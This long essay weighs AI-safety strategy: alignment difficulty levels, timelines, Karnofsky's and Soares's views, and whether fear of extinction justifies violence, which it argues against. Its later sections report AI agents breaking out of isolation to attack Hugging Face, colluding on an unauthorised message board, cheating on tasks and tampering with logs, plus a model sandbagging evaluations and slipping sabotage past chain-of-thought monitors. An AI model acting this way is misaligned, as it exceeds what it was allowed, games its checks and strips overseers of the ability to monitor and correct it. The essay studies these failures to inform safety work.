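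Trial and error could fail because AI's abilities jump so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or because an AI system behaves well to deceive its makers. Wentworth thinks simpler problems are more robust reasons to expect it to fail. If a manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his screen, they will soon write software that fails silently. He sees the same flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method where people rate an AI system's behaviour and training favours whatever they rate highly. RLHF fixes some problems but also selects for problems that the raters overlook.

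Sometimes nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. It works perfectly and he shares the plans, but he never thought to ask whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. Advice from another AI system might not help. He compares the user to a medieval lord with two advisers, one of whom warns that a strange powder will explode while the other describes it as useful magic. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right. Feedback can also come too late, as with leaded petrol, which damaged people's minds for decades before the harm was clear.

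These examples make it plausible that most of the failure lies where trial and error breaks down. But as one of Wentworth's readers pointed out, the conclusion also requires that effort can change the outcome there. Technical fields make most of their progress by trial and error, so work without it will probably achieve less. The reader also thought it misleading to say that trial and error either works or fails, since fields differ in how soon they get feedback, how good it is and how often they can try again.

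The worked example shows how much this false dichotomy matters. Suppose trial and error works well in easy worlds, partly in medium worlds and not at all in hard ones. If it counts as "failing" in both medium and hard worlds, Wentworth's conclusion is right, since together they account for 1.7 points, or 85%, of the expected gain. But medium worlds provide 1.5 of those points. A researcher who took his advice to mean the worlds where feedback is useless would be pursuing only the remaining 0.2 points.

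Some effort can also turn a hard problem into a medium one. Researchers can sometimes restate a problem so that they can test solutions on small examples. Methods for reading neural networks are valuable largely because they might make hidden problems visible enough to fix. Leaded petrol was only a partial failure, because governments eventually banned it. A way to detect the harm ten years earlier would have achieved a great deal.

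### How hard alignment might be

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities much as the example does. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

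Anthropic aims its research mainly at intermediate scenarios, where it expects research to make the most difference, but it also plans for the others. It calls this a "portfolio approach". If a pessimistic scenario turned out to be true, the company would gather evidence that safety methods can't work and warn others. It does not say how likely it thinks each scenario is.

That plan illustrates that some kinds of work help more than others in a given scenario. If alignment is impossible, more alignment research won't improve the chance of survival, but convincing evidence that it is impossible might improve it a lot. Anthropic also builds advanced AI systems, which it considers necessary for its research. Building them might help in an intermediate scenario but bring disaster closer in a pessimistic one. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off, but it is poorly placed to judge it because it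 makes its money from these systems.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) gives a finer scale, based on one that Olah described. At level 1, AI systems are safe without special training. At level 2, careful RLHF is enough. At level 6, overseers also need tools that detect deception inside a network. At level 8, experiments on the most capable systems are unsafe, so researchers need a theory in advance. At level 10, alignment is impossible. The methods in use in 2023 reached somewhere between levels 2 and 3.

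Olah advised working beyond the present margin of safety research, on methods that nobody would otherwise develop and that reduce the risk in at least some scenarios. If companies already have methods that are sufficient up to difficulty level 3, one that is sufficient up to level 4 saves only the worlds at level 4, because easier worlds were already safe and the new method fails in harder ones.

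For example, a researcher might give level 4 a 15% probability and level 8 a 10% probability. If she works on level 4, the method it requires becomes 10 percentage points more likely to be ready in time. If she works on level 8, the improvement is one point. Assuming the right method is enough for survival, working on level 4 raises the overall chance of survival by 1.5 points and working on level 8 raises it by 0.1, even though level 4 is only 1.5 times as likely as level 8.

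A method that helps in easy worlds may do harm in others. It can make a system look safe and sell better while leaving it dangerous, so that companies move faster with less reason to worry. People often fear this harm most for the hardest worlds. But in the worked example, hard worlds have only one percentage point of survival to lose, while medium worlds have 40. If a programme adds one point in easy worlds and removes two in medium ones, it changes the overall chance of survival by

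0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.3 points

Someone checking a project for hidden harm should therefore look hardest at the worlds where the outcome is still open.

### Paying to find out

Part of the effort could go into finding out which world we are in. Suppose there are three separate programmes, each useful in only one of the three worlds, with the gains in the table. Someone who has to choose without knowing will pick the programme for medium worlds and can expect 1.5 points. If she could find out first, she could expect 2.0, a third more. The gloomy forecaster would benefit proportionally more from finding out, because her expected gain would almost double, from 0.45 points to 0.87.

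*Understanding how hard alignment is* argues that even if alignment is hard, finding out how hard it is may be significantly easier than solving it. A mathematician may be able to show that a problem is very difficult without coming close to solving it. But the post also says that attempts to find predictions on which optimists and pessimists disagree have not been particularly successful. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, people in those scenarios may not learn that they need to stop AI development until it is too late.

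### Short and long timelines

People also have to decide which arrival date to prepare for. An AI "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will transform the world or reach some related threshold. A common view is that people should concentrate on short timelines, even if longer ones are just as likely, because their work would matter more if AI came soon.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, tests this view by comparing worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It calls the expected impact of an effort in a given world "leverage", and treats the likelihood of that world separately. Leverage is the same as the gain in the worked example, except that it also counts how good the future would be.

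There are two reasons to focus on scenarios in which AI comes soon. Fewer people will have worked on the danger, so each person's work matters more, and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher, so there is more risk to reduce. The reason to focus on later scenarios is that people would have more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem.

Forethought also considers how well the future would go without a takeover, which the usual argument leaves out. Preventing a takeover is worth more when that future would be better. According to the note, a future without a takeover is 30 to 50% more valuable if the change comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, mainly because a sudden change makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. The 2035 future is also 55 to 90% more valuable than the 2045 one, in which authoritarian governments such as China's would probably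 have more influence. Reducing risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world is therefore worth about as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would plausibly manage this. Funders probably would not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so short a time. Forethought tentatively favours 2045 for people who want to improve a future without a takeover. All of these conclusions rest on guesses, and the two people who made the estimates say that on a different day they might easily have found the future most valuable on short timelines.

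Anyone who starts from p(doom) alone can make opposite mistakes about which AI timeline to prepare for. A pessimist may prepare for a late arrival, reasoning that if humanity survives, AI probably came late. An optimist may reason that if humanity dies, AI probably came suddenly and soon, and so prepare for an early arrival. Both choose a timeline by asking when AI probably arrived, given survival or extinction, without considering what they could change.

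*Timelines to what?* applies the calculation to a personal choice. A student is deciding whether to start work at once or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If she plans for a single date, the end of 2033, the options are equal, because five years at 1.4 times her ordinary effectiveness achieve as much as seven years at her ordinary effectiveness.

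The post replaces the single date with a spread. It assumes that 15% of the important decisions about AI come before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and the rest later, when the degree no longer matters. Starting at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores slightly more, 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. The post then gives work before 2029 triple weight, because the problem is more neglected then and it is easier to see what to do. This raises the score for starting at once to 90, while the score for the degree stays at 63.

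The post says that its multipliers may be "totally wrong", but they need not be exact, because any multiplier above 1.2 for the early years makes the degree score lower than starting work at once. A more doubtful assumption is that the student would be as effective in her first two years of work as later. If she achieved only a third as much while learning the job, starting at once would score 60 again and the degree would score higher.

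Toby Ord gives more weight to slow projects in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But his own figures give only a one in five chance that transformative AI will come within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He grants that immediate work has an advantage because the field is still small, but he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

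Ord thinks that governments prepare too little for an early arrival of AI, and that people who already work on AI risk may prepare too little for a late one. Some extra focus on an early arrival makes sense because much of the work for a late one can wait. A group of researchers might think AI is equally likely to come in ten years or in twenty. If it hasn't come after ten, all of them will spend the next decade preparing for the later date. To put equal work into both dates, they would have to spend the whole first decade preparing for the earlier one.

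This reasoning does not apply to work that can't be rushed at the end. A new research field needs years to train its first students, who then need years to train others. *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* adds that a war or some other disaster could remove people's ability to steer events before transformative AI arrives, which is a reason to discount plans that depend on the distant future.

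### When forecasters disagree

Someone who can't tell which forecaster is right can work out how much an action would help if each were right, then average the results. Say one expert puts humanity's chance of survival at 1% and another at 99%, and a government minister thinks each is equally likely to be right. One more bit would add 0.98 percentage points if the pessimist is right and 0.5 if the optimist is, or about 0.7 on average. If she instead averaged the forecasts first, she would get 50%, where the logistic success curve is steepest, and would wrongly conclude that the extra bit adds 16.7 points.

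The minister's 50% reflects her own ignorance and may be a poor guide to how open the outcome is. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* draws this distinction for a related question, whether humanity will flourish if it survives. If many copies of today's civilization started from slightly different conditions, the share of surviving copies that went on to flourish would be a guide to how much effort can change. A person's credence also includes doubt about what that share is. Similarly, if nearly all the copies met the same fate when it came to survival, extra effort would rarely change the outcome, even for someone who had no idea which fate it was.

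The minister should also pay attention to forecasts she thinks are probably wrong. Suppose she thinks an expert who considers the outcome truly balanced has a 10% chance of being right, and each of the other two has a 45% chance. One more bit then adds 2.3 points on average, and 1.7 of them come from the case in which the balanced forecast is right. If some projects suit that case better, it should shape her plans more than the other two cases combined.

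A little doubt also changes the advice for the gloomy forecaster in the worked example, who favoured hard worlds because she gave them a 90% probability. Suppose a colleague accepts the table's probabilities of 30, 30 and 40%. If she thinks there is even a 4% chance that he is right, medium worlds become her best choice.

Ord thinks that people should give their rivals' forecasts far more than 4% of the weight. Well-informed experts have disagreed about timelines for years, so anyone who holds a narrow forecast must believe that she sees more clearly than nearly all of them. On average, a peer will see more clearly than she does half the time. Equal weights are not always right, because some experts have thought much harder about the question than others, and ten who rely on the same argument do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

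Ord warns that broad uncertainty does not justify choosing the most convenient timeline, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026. In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares a politician who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. The mayor is told that there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year, but carries on as before because the experts also consider it credible that nothing will happen.

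Planning mainly to avoid regret would also be a mistake. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the page for the same interview, lists this as an error. If Ord writes his book and transformative AI arrives first, he will regret writing it. To rule out that regret, he would have to abandon the book and lose its benefits in the four cases out of five where there is time for it.

### Dividing the work

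If everyone in the field made the same calculation and acted on it, they would all work on medium worlds until the easy progress there ran out. *Concave and convex altruism* describes the usual pattern, in which extra help makes less difference to a project that already has plenty. The field therefore needs people working on several worlds, even if each person can identify the one that matters most.

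*Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* proposes dividing alignment work in proportion to how likely each level of difficulty is. If there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that it is easy and a 5% chance that it will solve itself, then three quarters of the work should go to the hardest version of the problem. This prevents a field from ignoring a likely possibility because its members find it unfashionable or hopeless. Taken literally, though, it would also assign 5% of the researchers to the scenario in which alignment solves itself and no work is needed.

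A better division takes account of what people can achieve as well. Suppose that in each world, every doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount to the chance of survival, and that these amounts are in the ratio of the gains in the table. The next person to join a group of n then adds roughly

P(world) × gain in that world / n

People are best divided among the worlds when this figure is the same for each, because otherwise someone could do more good by moving. The number of people working on each world should therefore be proportional to its probability times its gain.

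| World | 100 researchers divided by probability alone | Divided by probability × gain | The same for the gloomy forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| Medium | 30 | 75 | 46 |
| Hard | 40 | 10 | 52 |

The gloomy forecaster thinks hard worlds deserve the most effort, but she should still want nearly half the field to work on the others. A colleague who prepares for a medium world may be no more optimistic than she is. If the field is already close to the right balance, she has no reason to persuade him to work on hard worlds instead.

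A newcomer's best choice depends on how many people already work on each kind of world. If 40 of the 100 researchers work on easy worlds, 55 on medium ones and 5 on hard ones, the next person adds most by joining the five, even if the original probabilities still hold. Medium worlds still account for 75% of the gain per unit of effort, but they have eleven times as many people as hard ones. If fifty newcomers work this out separately and all choose hard worlds, each will add far less than expected. They could avoid this by finding out what the others plan to do before committing.

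Personal ability may matter more than any of these figures. *Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* points out that some people can make progress if alignment is easy but not in the worst case. They should work on the version they can help with. The assumption about doubling also fails for projects that need a minimum size. Three people can't run large experiments on advanced AI systems, so a field that splits into too many small groups may get nothing from some of them.

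A field can also look for plans that work in several worlds, instead of assigning a separate group to each. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends, and warns that the plan fails if any one of them does. But one of the conditions is met if developers can either align the first AI system they use for alignment research or easily spot that it is misaligned. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the condition would be met 75% of the time. To benefit from the second option, developers would need people already working on ways to spot misalignment, even while they expect to align the system at the first attempt.

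## Counting on luck and many small improvements

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in March 2023 that humanity might survive advanced AI without a good plan. He called this "success without dignity", in answer to Yudkowsky. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the groups working on existential risk from AI hardly grow in size or influence and never discover anything very surprising. He didn't mean this to reassure anyone, and the figure doesn't account for dangers other than takeover.

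He thought people should strongly presume that luck could be enough, because takeover is a fairly specific event and those who call it nearly certain should have to prove it. One reader agreed with the presumption and with where he put the burden of proof, but did not think the presumption was strong. The inventors of social media and modern processed food did little to prevent the harm that followed, so the reader thought a good outcome from AI would take a radical change for the better, not just the absence of a catastrophe. The reader added that general expectations like these can't settle much, and that arguments about how hard alignment is and how fast AI will advance matter far more.

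### A route that needs no breakthrough

In the first stage of Karnofsky's route, companies build AI systems about as capable as people, and these turn out to be manageable. He thought aligning them might be trivial or fiendishly hard, depending on how accurately people reward good behaviour in training, whether a system learns to do what they meant or to fool them, and whether capable systems naturally form ambitious goals. It would also depend on whether people check each step of the work or only the final result, because a system judged only on the result can earn its reward through steps that nobody saw or would have approved.

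In early 2023, developers trained their best models mostly to predict text. They added only a little reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Karnofsky considered this favourable because a model that has read a great deal already has a concept of doing what a supervisor hopes for, so a little reinforcement might be enough to train it to do that. He guessed that the situation would get worse.

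Companies could improve their odds with measures they already knew about, such as training some AI systems to argue that others are dangerous, testing systems in deliberately difficult situations, or training them on their own internal states to discourage dishonesty. Karnofsky could easily name ways for each to fail, but a system no cleverer than its overseers might find it hard to defeat even a basic check.

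In the second stage, people use the manageable systems against later dangers. Stronger AI would still arrive, and careless or malicious people would eventually get hold of it. But large numbers of the manageable systems could study alignment and help enforce safety standards. They might find a cheap alignment method that also works on stronger systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments step in. They might become so good at repairing security holes that people could contain even very capable AI.

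AI workers would speed up dangerous research as well as safety research. Karnofsky answers that safety research would not have to keep pace for long, because one decisive success could be enough. Once safe systems greatly outnumbered dangerous ones, people could use the safe ones to keep that advantage.

### What messy successes prove

Karnofsky expects society to handle AI badly, with imperfect security, standards that companies can game, and reckless people even in the best laboratories. But flawed safeguards may still protect people, and he thinks most successful ventures look similarly flawed up close. His examples include organisations he helped to build, the eradication of smallpox, and whatever has prevented the use of nuclear weapons since 1945.

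This is a good reply to anyone who infers doom from incompetence alone. It doesn't show that success is likely, because he chose only successes, and most failures would look messy too. The smallpox campaign could also lose ground in one district and try again, whereas there may be no second attempt after an AI takeover. The nuclear example is a closer comparison, but people who have survived a danger for 80 years can't easily tell whether they were careful or lucky.

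### Two strategies

Karnofsky contrasts people who believe that only a miracle can help with people who, like him, think that every bit helps. The first group concentrates on gaining time for a miracle to happen and on finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. The second group values safety research and better security, but also clear communication, knowledge of current AI, and a good reputation with regulators and the public.

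He suspects that the first view suits people who would rather think about hard problems than deal with public relations. That may be true of some, but people who enjoy running organisations have just as much reason to like the second view.

A better way to choose is to ask where humanity stands on the logistic success curve. Suppose 30 separate improvements each raise the odds of survival by 5%. Together they multiply the odds by about 4.3, which raises a 10% chance of survival to 32% but a 0.1% chance to only 0.43%. Karnofsky thinks humanity is not at the bottom of the curve, so he places a high value on small improvements. Going from 0.1% to an even chance would require multiplying the odds by 999, and a pessimist can reasonably call anything that does so a miracle.

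Some well-meant measures will also make things worse. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies may reduce some dangers but make it easier for a few people to seize power. Spreading AI widely has the opposite effects. Karnofsky thinks nearly every attempt to help carries this kind of risk, so "every bit helps" can't mean that every safety measure is worth adopting.

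### Three objections and how they combine

Karnofsky lists three common arguments that his route is hopeless. One is that AI may far surpass its overseers so quickly that it skips the stage of manageable, human-level systems. He expects perhaps only months between human-level AI and something much more capable, but thinks AI workers could do a lot in that time. Another is that no system can reach human-level ability without dangerous ambitions. The last is that attack may be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even when safe ones outnumber them. He replies that people have occasionally wanted to cause mass destruction at any cost to themselves, but haven't managed it on that scale.

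He considers each argument plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. Suppose each has a 40% chance and any one of them would be fatal. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%

If they all depend on the same unknown fact, so that all are right or all are wrong, the chance is 60%. The same three estimates can therefore imply that takeover is probable or improbable.

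In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) within present lifetimes above 90%. He calls the danger "disjunctive", meaning there are many separate ways to fail. He thinks humanity can survive only if the leading developers have enough time and a workable plan for using AI to prevent disaster, and researchers notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The first company to build AGI would also have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

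He doesn't just multiply these probabilities, because a civilization that can solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. However many problems he lists, humanity's chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about its competence. But he thinks its competence is low, and cites the United States government's ban on private Covid tests early in the pandemic. One commenter objected that he had left out the premise that a rogue AI would certainly win.

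### When safeguards fail together

A shared cause makes success more likely when several things all have to go right, but less likely when only one of several safeguards has to work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with only one safeguard.

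Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a chance *c* of some problem that defeats every safeguard at once, and that otherwise each of *n* safeguards fails independently 10% of the time. The risk is then

c + (1 − c) × 0.1ⁿ

| Number of safeguards | Risk if c = 5% | Risk if c = 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 5.95% | 85.15% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 85.02% |

If the shared problem is unlikely, a second safeguard removes more than eight percentage points of risk. If the probability of the shared problem, *c*, is 85%, the second safeguard removes only 1.35 points, while lowering *c* to 75% would remove nine points even with only one safeguard. Someone who thinks a shared problem is likely should work on reducing *c* and leave additional safeguards to others.

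Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques that companies can adopt cheaply, such as RLHF, share almost all their weaknesses because they all fit into the same training process. More expensive proposals share fewer. Six of the seven techniques, including some of the expensive ones, would fail if AI systems applied what they learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways. The comparison rests on Dung and Mai's own judgement and covers only a sample of techniques, but it points to a clear problem for Karnofsky's approach, which is that a company can add many cheap safeguards and hardly reduce the risk.

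### Soares's shared cause

That last weakness is close to the one that worries Soares most. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he argues that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and they came to enjoy sex and good food, but they invented contraception once they were clever enough. Soares expects AI systems to behave well in training, then pursue something else when their abilities suddenly extend much further. He is pessimistic mainly because he sees almost nobody working on the problem, and he doubts that it is beyond human ability.

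Soares and Karnofsky discussed a version of this in late 2022, and Karnofsky summarised the conversation in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. They imagined a much larger version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that learns to imitate an alignment researcher called Alice and gets only about ten episodes of reinforcement learning. Karnofsky chose a method he considered unusually safe, since a perfect copy of a decent person should be safe too.

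Soares thought even this would probably go wrong. To predict what Alice does at the frontier of her field, the model has to learn how she overcomes obstacles, gains options and rethinks her aims. These habits are useful for almost any goal, and human writing contains many examples of them. The model would need much more training to learn to avoid obviously dangerous actions in situations unlike any it had seen, so it would become capable of useful research, and dangerous, before it became reliably safe.

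Karnofsky replied that a system could do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many other ways and without reconsidering its goals. He also thought avoiding egregious acts might be fairly easy to learn. If this training method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI, he would consider plain luck a real possibility. At 10% or less, he would agree that humanity needed big advances.

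Soares was about 85% confident in his argument, which leaves roughly a 15% chance that the method would work. That falls between Karnofsky's two thresholds. But Soares said his overall pessimism didn't depend on this argument. Neither man could cite an experiment. Soares's confidence came from repeatedly imagining how such training would go. Karnofsky distrusted that approach, but admitted that his own view was also a judgement call.

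### More reinforcement learning, and agents that cheated

Karnofsky's favourable picture of training no longer holds. According to a later review of the discussion, reinforcement learning looks more important since the success of o1 and o3, OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. Developers now often use a program to check a system's final answer and reward the system if the answer is correct. Karnofsky considered this kind of result-based training more dangerous, although he had expected a shift towards it.

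During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main cause was an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer, suspects it was key that the incident happened while OpenAI was training a new model.

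*The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. When a model completed a task in May after using a message board, training rewarded the result, which made the model more likely to use another board later.

OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents in separate test environments had shared an unauthorised message board (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

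The incident counts against Karnofsky's hope for accurate reinforcement. It also weakens the idea of using AI systems to watch each other, since agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated, though nobody had trained them to monitor other AI systems. Noticing warning signs is one of the conditions on Soares's list, but OpenAI missed or failed to act on several in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

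Yet the agents seem to have been pursuing a better score, not control over people, and humanity survived to learn from the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards it uses for released products would have detected the attack. If so, an ordinary precaution the company already had could have made a large difference, much as Karnofsky would expect. However, this is easier to say now that the attack is known. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company for treating a deep problem as a mostly ordinary one.

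### Better behaviour that is harder to check

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The company had used the Hugging Face incident to build a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

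These results favour Karnofsky's view, because they suggest that a company can find and correct a fault within weeks. But OpenAI tested its own product against a failure it already knew about. Soares predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* that alignment scores would improve before the dangerous jump in abilities, and that this improvement would create false security. He admits that this makes his view hard to refute before the jump happens. Good scores are therefore weak evidence against him, though they would be stronger evidence if they held up in far more capable models.

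At the same time, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which overseers can search for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

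This makes some of the good news harder to interpret. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 80 cases. If they catch only 40 cases with a new model, it may have misbehaved half as often, or just as often but less visibly. This doubt applies less to the test based on Hugging Face, because overseers can see from a model's actions whether it attacked the wrong target.

The trend may also continue. Astra uses "looped" Transformers, which pass information repeatedly through the same parts of the network, so a model can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.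 *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that in a year, monitoring the chain of thought will very probably no longer do the job it does now. Losing that monitoring would remove an easy check that Karnofsky's first stage could have used, and weaken every safeguard that depends on it.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

The best recent evidence for Karnofsky's second stage comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents try to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's rules. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the result with the others before trying again.

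The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150.

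In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment test. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Karnofsky's second stage depends on less capable systems helping to align stronger ones in this way, though Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

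The results bear directly on Karnofsky's dispute with Soares. Karnofsky had said that Soares should change his mind if AI systems trained by roughly current methods did impressive alignment research without becoming dangerous. He wanted work that seriously grappled with the problem and went beyond existing research. The Anthropic agents' work doesn't clearly meet that standard, because people chose the faults and the tests, and the agents mostly refined known methods. When the fault was flattery, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same basic approach.

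The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by luck. Monitors caught these attempts, and none became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The researchers studied only faults that people can already measure, and did not check whether the corrections last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also expect alignment research to slow down when faults take days of work to appear, so it could fall behind research on AI's abilities.

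The study supports Karnofsky's claim that AI can add many small improvements cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent compared with the $150 paid to each human researcher. It provides little evidence about Soares's claim that one unsolved problem could make all those improvements fail. If agents can take over fixing the measurable faults, human researchers have more reason to work on the problems that nobody has a test for.

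## Whether desperation justifies extreme measures

Someone who expects research, small improvements and luck all to fall short may start to consider acts she would normally rule out. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. Everyone's life is at stake, and that matters more than any ordinary wrong.
2. Ordinary means, such as research and lawful campaigning, will almost certainly fail.
3. So lying, sabotage or violence is permissible if it might help.

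Desperation justifies an extreme act only if the act would do more good than harm. A possible benefit is not enough, because almost any act might help, and an extreme act might also ruin somebody else's chance of success.

People who reject the pessimists' forecasts also use this argument, usually to discredit the pessimists, and they leave out the same premise. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several who say that anyone who truly feared extinction would turn to violence, so pessimists who condemn it must be cowardly or insincere.

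### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to court documents, he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026), which also reported new information about his mental health. At that point no court had convicted him.

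Two days after the attack, police arrested two more people over a gunshot near the house. OpenAI said the next day that the shot was unrelated to Altman, but later that week Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) still called any connection unclear.

Groups that campaign against advanced AI condemned the Molotov attack on Sam Altman's home. PauseAI, which wants to halt the technology's development, wished Altman and his family safety. It said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no other involvement with the group. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that a moderator had warned him in December after he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said it did not condone any violence, according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail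 hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

A single case can't show how often fear of extinction leads to violence. Anger at AI also has other sources, such as lost jobs. Mowshowitz was most alarmed by members of the public who went on Instagram to cheer the attack for reasons unrelated to extinction. Threats come from the other side too. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said that an investor had called for violence against him.

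### Why an attack would not stop AI

Yudkowsky responded to the attack with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which argues that, morality aside, private violence could not save humanity. If one executive disappeared, the company would appoint another. If one company closed, its rivals would buy its computer chips. If a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later, and AI would keep advancing.

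He contrasts this with causes in which partial success counts. Preventing one coal-fired power station from being built leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. But shutting down 5% of AI research, he argues, would only delay everyone's death slightly rather than saving 5% of humanity.

Yudkowsky compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies because his child has cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One reader objected that the comparison misses an attacker's reasoning, because he probably sees Altman as one of the people driving the race to build AI and hopes to gain time by removing him.

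Extra time would be valuable if people used it to solve alignment or agree on a treaty. But a treaty needs support from governments and the public, and an attack makes people less willing to listen to anyone who shares the attacker's fears. Delaying AI by a few months is not worth making that support harder to win.

Yudkowsky also cites statistics that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often than violent ones, especially in countries with functioning police. One reader pointed out that the American revolutionaries took up arms and won, and that victorious movements tend to hide or excuse their violence afterwards. Another replied that revolutions succeed through civil war, which is very different from a lone attack in a modern state.

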